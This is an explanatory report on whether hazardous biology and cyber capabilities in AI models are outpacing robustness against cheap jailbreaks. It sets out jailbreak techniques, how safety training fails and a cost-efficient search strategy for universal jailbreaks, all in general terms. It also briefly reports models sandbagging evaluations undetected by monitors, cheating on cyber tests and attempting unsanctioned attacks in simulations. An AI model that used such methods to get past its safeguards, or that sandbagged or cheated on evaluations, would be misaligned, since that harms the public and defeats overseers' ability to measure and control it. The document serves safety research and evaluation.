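# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Outpacing Protection Against Cheap Jailbreaks

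## What it means for capability to outpace robustness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal about biology, chemistry and computer security. Some of this knowledge could help a person make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Developers put safeguards around their models to block such help, but since the early days of ChatGPT people have been finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give it anyway. Capability outpaces robustness if models become able to help cause mass harm and getting past their safeguards still takes little money or effort.

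No single answer holds for the whole field, as two results from July 2026 show. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 jailbreaks against four companies' flagship models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Hundreds worked reliably against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same month, researchers at the networking company Cisco found no model fully resistant. They got biological weapon information out of major chatbots within five conversational turns, with success rates as high as 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Both findings can be true because Timm and colleagues counted only attacks that work on most of the requests in a domain, and a model can answer some dangerous requests without being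 vulnerable to any such attack.

Robustness also varies by domain and date, so a claim that capability has outpaced it means little unless it specifies both, along with the model and the attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Xander Davies compared models by how long a team at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to break them. For one model, the team needed about five hours on requests for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Of two models released six months apart, the team broke the earlier one in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one.

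### A comparison of two quantities

Capability outpaces robustness when a model has a hazardous capability, meaning one that could materially help someone cause mass casualties or severe damage, and reaching that capability costs less than a plausible attacker would spend. Let C be what the attacker must expect to pay for a jailbreak that works reliably, and B the most that attacker would pay. A model with the hazardous capability has a gap when C < B, while a model without it has no gap even if C is zero. Because B depends on the attacker, the same model can have a gap for a state's intelligence service but not for a lone extremist with a few hundred dollars.

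The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, describes how developers usually decide when to add safeguards. A company sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Crossing a threshold shows that safeguards are due, but not how hard they are to break. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies publish two kinds of test, one of the model without safeguards and one of the safeguards under attack, because either alone can hide a problem.

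Attempts to score individual jailbreaks have moved towards the same comparison. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, modelled on the CVSS scores that security teams give to software flaws. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework. Ease of deployment is not quite the same as C, because a jailbreak that took weeks to find can be copied in seconds.

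"Outpace" also implies change over time. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave compared the slopes of capability and robustness as models scale. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly than capability, stays the same if both improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster. Gleave later pointed out in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that more capable models are worth more effort to break. B therefore tends to rise as well, so C alone doesn't show whether a gap is opening. One could open even if safeguards get harder to defeat every year.

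### How a developer guards a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can therefore intervene at several points between a request and its answer.

An input filter scores the request before it reaches the model. Refusal training has already taught the model to turn down harmful requests, using worked examples, human feedback or another model's ratings. OpenAI has also trained one model to attack another, so that the target learns from the attacks. Most current models reason in writing before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs that a harmful answer is coming. Probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, do a similar job with little extra computation. An output filter then scores the answer. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's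 filters are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

Other safeguards work after the conversation. Developers can review accounts and ban those that keep setting off the filters, although Gleave regards bans as weak for now because resellers make new accounts easy to get. Developers can also fix a vulnerability once they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually do this, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report vulnerabilities to them.

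A jailbreak has to get past every active layer of protection. For instance, scrambled text might get past an input filter that cannot decode it, but the model might then spell out the request in its reasoning, where a monitor flags it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model without the developer's filters, and retrain it to stop refusing.

### One harmful answer and a universal jailbreak

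*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak attack. An attacker wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if it gets a single on-topic answer to P, and the paper did not grade the quality of the answers.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, likens a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key". FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful process requires.

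A universal jailbreak is valuable because a harmful project can take many exchanges with a model. Suppose a project needs forty answers. An attacker who has to find a new jailbreak for each one must search forty times, and each search leaves a trail of refused requests that the developer could notice. An attacker with a universal jailbreak has to search only once. Gleave's example is an attacker who wants to break into computer systems and needs help finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and then using that code against a target. A jailbreak that works only for finding flaws doesn't help with the other two steps. FAR.AI measures success within a domain instead of across all of them because an attacker usually needs help in only one. The people who write ransomware, for example, are mostly not the people who build bombs.

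Gleave also thinks there is a case that universal jailbreaks get too much attention. A single targeted jailbreak could do great damage if it extracts the key step in making a complicated weapon. This seems most worrying for an attacker who can already do nearly everything else. Universal jailbreaks still seem like the right thing to measure for novices, who need help at every stage and may not know which question is the important one.

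### What "cheap" means

People measure how hard a jailbreak is by the dollars, expert hours or skill it takes, and the same model can look more robust by one measure than by another.

Dollars are a suitable measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak by automated search, in which a program tries one combination of known techniques after another and the attacker pays the developer's usual fee for each attempt. FAR.AI estimated this cost for the four models it tested, with results from $58 to more than $14,000. Those figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone else, Timm and colleagues present them only as a measure of relative difficulty.

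Davies measures resistance to jailbreaks in expert hours, while calling the unit rough. The best-defended models of 2026, from OpenAI and Anthropic, take a determined expert weeks rather than hours to jailbreak, according to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of the Gleave interview.

Skill matters because many would-be attackers have little of it and cannot easily hire someone with more. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes, so attackers needed little more skill than the ability to copy and paste.

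An attacker can often use less of one of these resources by using more of another. On the two weaker models in FAR.AI's test, 500 combinations assembled by hand by an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as 1,000 random ones, so expertise saved money. Once a jailbreak is posted, others can copy it using almost none of these resources until the developer fixes it.

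### Two early expectations

Early on, Davies recalls, people thought that once models got a bit smarter, they would understand the situation well enough not to hand over harmful information. Gleave wrote in a 2023 essay that the AI safety community had often assumed robustness would come as systems became more capable and general. The idea has some merit. If a trick works because a model is incompetent, fewer such tricks should work on a more competent model. Gleave granted that capability often helps, as when image classifiers become more robust with pretraining, the initial phase of learning from a very large body of data.

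The opposing expectation, which Gleave's essay favoured, was that easily caused failures would persist. It was based on a decade of disappointing results against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets them wrong. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that a model labels guacamole with 99% confidence. Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in 2013, and progress on defences was slow despite the hundreds or thousands of papers that followed. By Gleave's figures, the best models of early 2023 correctly classified 91.0% of ordinary images on ImageNet, a standard test, while a leading defence could guarantee only 54.6% against alterations too small for a person to see. That is less than the 62% an undefended network achieved on ordinary images in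 2012.

Superhuman skill did not guarantee safety either. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of their games. Go was a demanding test of the optimistic view because Go programs are built to withstand opponents. Gleave gave a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy) and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

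It is debatable how far this carries over to jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier only has to produce one wrong label, whereas a useful jailbreak has to keep a model coherent and helpful for thousands of words without setting off a monitor. Gleave has since come to think that defenders have the advantage against jailbreaks. The two expectations rest on different explanations of the failures. Scale should fix them if models fail because they aren't capable enough, but it might not if the cause is how developers train models.

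### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues argued for the training explanation, and proposed two ways in which safety training breaks down.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. The prompt might demand an opening phrase after which a refusal would read very oddly, or forbid the usual wording of refusals. The conflict is built into the training. OpenAI's objective for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4's training drew, includes a penalty for moving too far from the original pretrained model, so even safety training gives up some safety to stay close to that model.

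The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers much more than safety training does, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and sometimes answered requests in that form that it refused in plain English. Its greater capability had created this weakness, since the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand such requests.

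To test the account, Wei and colleagues used it to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 32 requests based on the developers' own safety testing, and at least one attack worked on each model for every request. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. Control experiments supported the proposed mechanism. Instructions that ruled out the language of refusal worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4, and reversing those instructions worked on none. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, but other kinds of attack still worked on it.

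Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either failure and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". For example, if a model can read Base64 but its filter cannot, the filter will not catch a request written in it.

Their account remains a hypothesis, because they had no access to the models' internals and could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the causes of jailbreaks are still insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide support for mismatched generalisation. The account is mainly about safety training, which is one of several layers of protection on a hosted model in 2026. It gives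 good reason to expect jailbreaks to get past that layer, but it doesn't show that cheap jailbreaks must get past all of them, and the parity condition leaves room for a developer to prevent that.

### The order of the judgement

When judging a particular model, it saves effort to look at its capabilities first, because a model with no hazardous capability leaves no gap, however weak its safeguards. If the model does have one, the next questions are how much effort or money a reliable jailbreak takes, and then how much of the capability survives, since a model may become less accurate when it answers under a jailbreak (the "jailbreak tax"). The effort or money needed today is a poor guide to the next model unless one also knows whether growing capability or deliberate engineering drives it, and how much that engineering burdens the developer and its users.

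Whether capability is outpacing robustness also depends on more than a single model. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try a weaker competitor or download an open-weight model, so the help available elsewhere limits how much is gained by making one model hard to jailbreak. The effort and money a jailbreak takes also have to be compared with what real attackers know, want and spend. Finally, a gap starts to matter when a hazardous capability comes within the means of someone who would use it.

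## Establishing that a model could help cause serious harm

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so evaluators use substitutes. They give the model specialist exam questions, compare novices who have a model with novices who don't, or have the model attack a simulated company network. Each substitute leaves out something a real attacker would have to do, so a strong result on one rarely proves that the model could help cause that kind of harm.

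The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks than for biology. A network attack happens entirely on computers, so a model can carry one out from start to finish while evaluators watch. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, usually by a person, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more that person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine and a textbook.

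### Knowledge tests

Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments. Anyone can look up a protocol, but seeing why one failed usually takes experience, so these questions come closer than textbook ones to testing what an attacker would lack. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The developer used only the 107 questions that don't need images. The similar Human Pathogen Capabilities Test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

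The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own private questions, whose answers they are less likely to have seen in training. People with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% on its biology set and 48% on its chemistry set. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that a model first beat the biologists in 2024, and that leading models had since moved far ahead of them, with chemistry catching up fast. AISI also found considerable progress in models' ability to write protocols and troubleshoot, but cautioned that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

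A low score on these tests is stronger evidence than a high one. If a model tries to explain why a cell culture died and can't, it probably can't coach a beginner through growing one. But a beginner may get little help even from a model that can explain it, if they don't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Leading models now outscore experts, which mainly removes one earlier reason for thinking them harmless.

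Outsiders also tend to know little about how a developer arrived at a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a set of criteria for what such reports should disclose. Even for its best-documented tests, the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 5 of 19 criteria in whole or in part. The report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23.

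### Novices with and without a model

A controlled trial gives more direct evidence because it measures what people can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who worked on computer-based biology problems with language models to novices who had only the ordinary internet. Access to models raised the mean score on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test from 10.4% to 41.3%. Across all the tests, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with a model (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The effect is large, but the study did not test whether participants could carry out laboratory work.

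The largest public trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 people could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. These included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

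Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Most of the other results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

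So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make ordinary novices several times more likely to succeed, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

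Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with exam results. The first is that experts write the exam questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. When participants wanted help assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. The second is that participants didn't make full use of the models, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

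The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the tasks together. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and learn to prompt the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The leading models of late 2026 are also more than a year newer than the ones their participants started with.

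### Simulated cyberattacks

AISI measures hacking ability in two main ways. Capture-the-flag tasks, in which a piece of data is hidden in a vulnerable system, test individual skills. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the attacker has to chain many skills together. Models completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% by December 2025. No model could do the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

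A cyber range called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials and move between machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

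By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Results depend on which version evaluators test. Epoch AI traced some of the doubts about Mythos Preview to benchmarks of an early internal version, which was about level with GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

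AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of those.

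The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with a security-reviewed design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Eight months before the announcement, the best model had finished a weakly defended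 network, with a route deliberately left open, in three of ten attempts.

Even Zero Energy was easier than many real targets. No security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The spring ranges also had no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the spring results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

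Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's report, suggests that the lack of defenders in test ranges matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. Attackers need evasion most when defenders are trying to catch them, so ranges without defenders probably make the newest models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run company. Still, British officials took the Zero Energy result seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

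A tight computing limit, on the other hand, makes a model look weaker than it is. To keep its shorter tasks comparable over time, AISI caps them at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), which it acknowledges understates what models can do. On the spring ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, because a model that reaches the flag by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it hasn't shown. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

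### When developers declared thresholds met

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for that tier. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) didn't establish that it had. They included trials of how much the model could help someone acquire biological weapons, red-teaming by experts and long virology tasks. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework.

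Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial on the whole did not get much further with access to models, including Opus 4, than without it. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out serious uplift. A trial that nine people finished couldn't rule it out either, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to add them.

Anthropic assesses its 2026 models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1, and did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the autumn. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remained at High in biology and chemistry.

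Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. It knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since May. Labour-intensive evaluations are hard for outsiders to repeat, so for now anyone judging whether a model has reached CB-2 has to rely heavily on the developer.

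In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming Astra model, and on 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met that threshold. A model qualifies as Critical if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

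OpenAI first tested Astra on turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

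Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although it thought offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The two assessments may be compatible, because OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first route to Critical. But the definition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples are a browser and an operating system. The declaration therefore seems to rest partly on extrapolation.

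Developers judge that leading models of autumn 2026 have hazardous capabilities in both biology and cybersecurity. Reaching CB-1 or High is enough to support that conclusion, even if the companies are wrong about the higher level. The cyber judgement is better supported because a government institute has watched the models do the work, whereas the best laboratory evidence on biology comes from models that are now old.

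### Safeguards on and off

A model that refuses a test question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. If a model can answer 80 of 100 virology questions but refuses 60 of those 80, it scores 20. Anyone who treats that score as its real ability would badly underestimate what the model could do once jailbroken.

Evaluators can avoid this by testing a model in three forms: as released, without its outer filters, and in a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024. It randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with the ordinary model, or with a research version that answered biologically risky questions directly. The tasks covered all the main stages of creating a biological threat. If people do better with the research version than with the ordinary one, the difference is an estimate of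 how much refusals reduce the help people get from the model.

It is easy to miss that some cyber results come from a version of the model that the public does not get. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and warned that the results do not reflect public deployment. OpenAI's cyber scores for Astra come from a special access programme for defensive work, not from the default product. AISI also turned off Astra's classifiers in a separate test of whether the model would attack targets that were out of bounds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this let the institute see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

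Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly the most capability a jailbreak could release, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary user gets. A jailbroken model falls somewhere in between, because jailbreaking may make it less accurate. Removing only the filters doesn't show the upper limit if the model still refuses. For instance, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production filters but keep the refusal training, so they measure the protection that training provides rather than the model's full capability.

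A model could also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those tests, so the result is not evidence that Astra held back in its capability tests. But a low score, the most informative result a knowledge test can give, means little unless the evaluators can also show that the model was performing as well as it could.

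## Measuring what it costs to break the safeguards

FAR.AI's dollar figures and AISI's expert hours are both estimates of C, the cost to jailbreak. The AI security company Gray Swan instead measures how often attempts succeed, and a low success rate does not by itself show that C is high.

### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

The July 2026 study by Timm and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to estimate what a jailbreak costs. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by presenting it as a gap to fill in an unfinished document. The other 44 modify such an attack, for example by adding a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The team wrote its own versions because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate in public.

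The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested a sample. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All were static attacks, so even when one included a second message, its wording didn't depend on the model's answer. The team left out adaptive attacks, which query the target repeatedly and change in response. These can work better against the best-defended models, but running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much.

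The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for technical details with little legitimate use. The other half are less technical but make the harmful purpose plain. The specialists agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, some of which could have an innocent explanation, so successful attacks in those two domains are slightly weaker evidence of dangerous help.

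Testing every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team instead ran three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Every attack faced 8 requests, and went on if it worked on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, and went on if they worked on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and counted as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 75%.

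An automated grader, built on a small OpenAI model, judged whether each jailbreak worked. To count, an answer had to be relevant to the request, help the attacker, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand to test the grader, which agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of those that were, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks. Neither the grader nor the red-teamers checked whether the answers were correct, so the study doesn't measure the "jailbreak tax", the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause.

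### From a search to a price

To turn these results into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak and is careful with money. The attacker takes a candidate from the pool, tries it on a few requests, and drops it if it does badly. If it does well, the attacker runs a longer test to make sure that it is reliable, and stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is:

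cost = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

In symbols, with some of the paper's notation simplified:

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average fee for one attempt at the developer's usual prices. K₁ is the number of requests in the quick screen (8), K is the number in the full test (103), and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker has to try an average of V / W candidates to find one that passes both.

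D corrects for near-duplicates, because ten working jailbreaks that are small variations on one idea give an attacker fewer independent ways in than ten unrelated ones. D is 1 if the working jailbreaks share no techniques beyond those common to the whole pool, and it grows as they share more.

The full test needs 103 requests because a mediocre jailbreak can look universal by luck in a shorter one. With 103 requests, an attacker has an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, if they accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing one that works only 75% of the time.

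Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 2% of candidates pass the screen, 1 in 100 is universal, and the duplicate factor is 2. Each candidate then takes 8 + 0.02 × 95 = 9.9 attempts on average, or about 50 cents. Testing 100 candidates costs $49.50, and the duplicate factor doubles this to $99. Without the screen, the attacker would run all 103 attempts on every candidate and pay $1,030. Most of the saving comes from quickly abandoning attacks that don't work. This takes patience and a little programming, but no deep understanding of language models.

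The formula includes only the fees for the target model. It leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of judging thousands of answers, a step that FAR.AI's toolkit automates. The attacker's own computing is a small expense for static attacks but could be a large one for adaptive attacks, which may run a second model for hours to improve their prompts. A fair comparison between the two kinds of attack therefore has to include that computing.

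### What the search cost

The table gives the formula's results, using attacks from the random pool.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

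People have also quoted $58 and $24 for Grok 4.5, but these figures come from a different calculation. The $58 is the average spent per universal jailbreak found by random search against Grok 4.5. The team found 63, which implies a total of about $3,700. The $24 is the same kind of average for cyber alone. It can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in several domains is counted once overall but also once in each of those domains.

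A real attacker probably needs only one jailbreak but has to be confident that it works, so the formula's $102 to $206 is a better estimate of C for Grok 4.5 than the average, which suits someone who wants jailbreaks in bulk. Cyber is the cheapest domain to break by the average, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains by the formula. This would happen if many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were close variants of each other, since the average counts each variant separately and the formula discounts them.

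*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Each of the 63 jailbreaks was universal in at least one domain, but none was universal in biology.

The dollar figures also depend on the attacker's assumed behavior. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen from no requests to 30, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order at every setting, so the ranking deserves more trust than any single price. Still, a person with ordinary savings could afford even the highest of these medians.

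Expertise affected the results more than any of these settings did. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 231 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 of 1,000 random combinations. Someone with that person's experience could expect to succeed against Grok 4.5 by the first or second try, and would spend most of the money on confirming that the jailbreak was reliable. Success rates for the red-teamer's combinations and the random ones rose and fell together across models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the red-teamer mostly left out techniques that don't help, rather than finding a new kind of weakness.

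### What ">$14,200" means

If a search finds no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The search doesn't justify that figure, because the next candidate might have worked. Timm and colleagues instead use a standard statistical rule. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share of working candidates could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Using three successes in the formula instead of zero gives the floor of $14,200.

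This floor applies only to a search that draws static attacks at random from FAR.AI's pool. An adaptive attack, or a technique that its inventor has kept private, could cost less. The floor also doesn't distinguish between the models that reached it. Claude Fable 5 in cyber and Grok 4.5 in biology have the same figure, but one may be far harder to break than the other.

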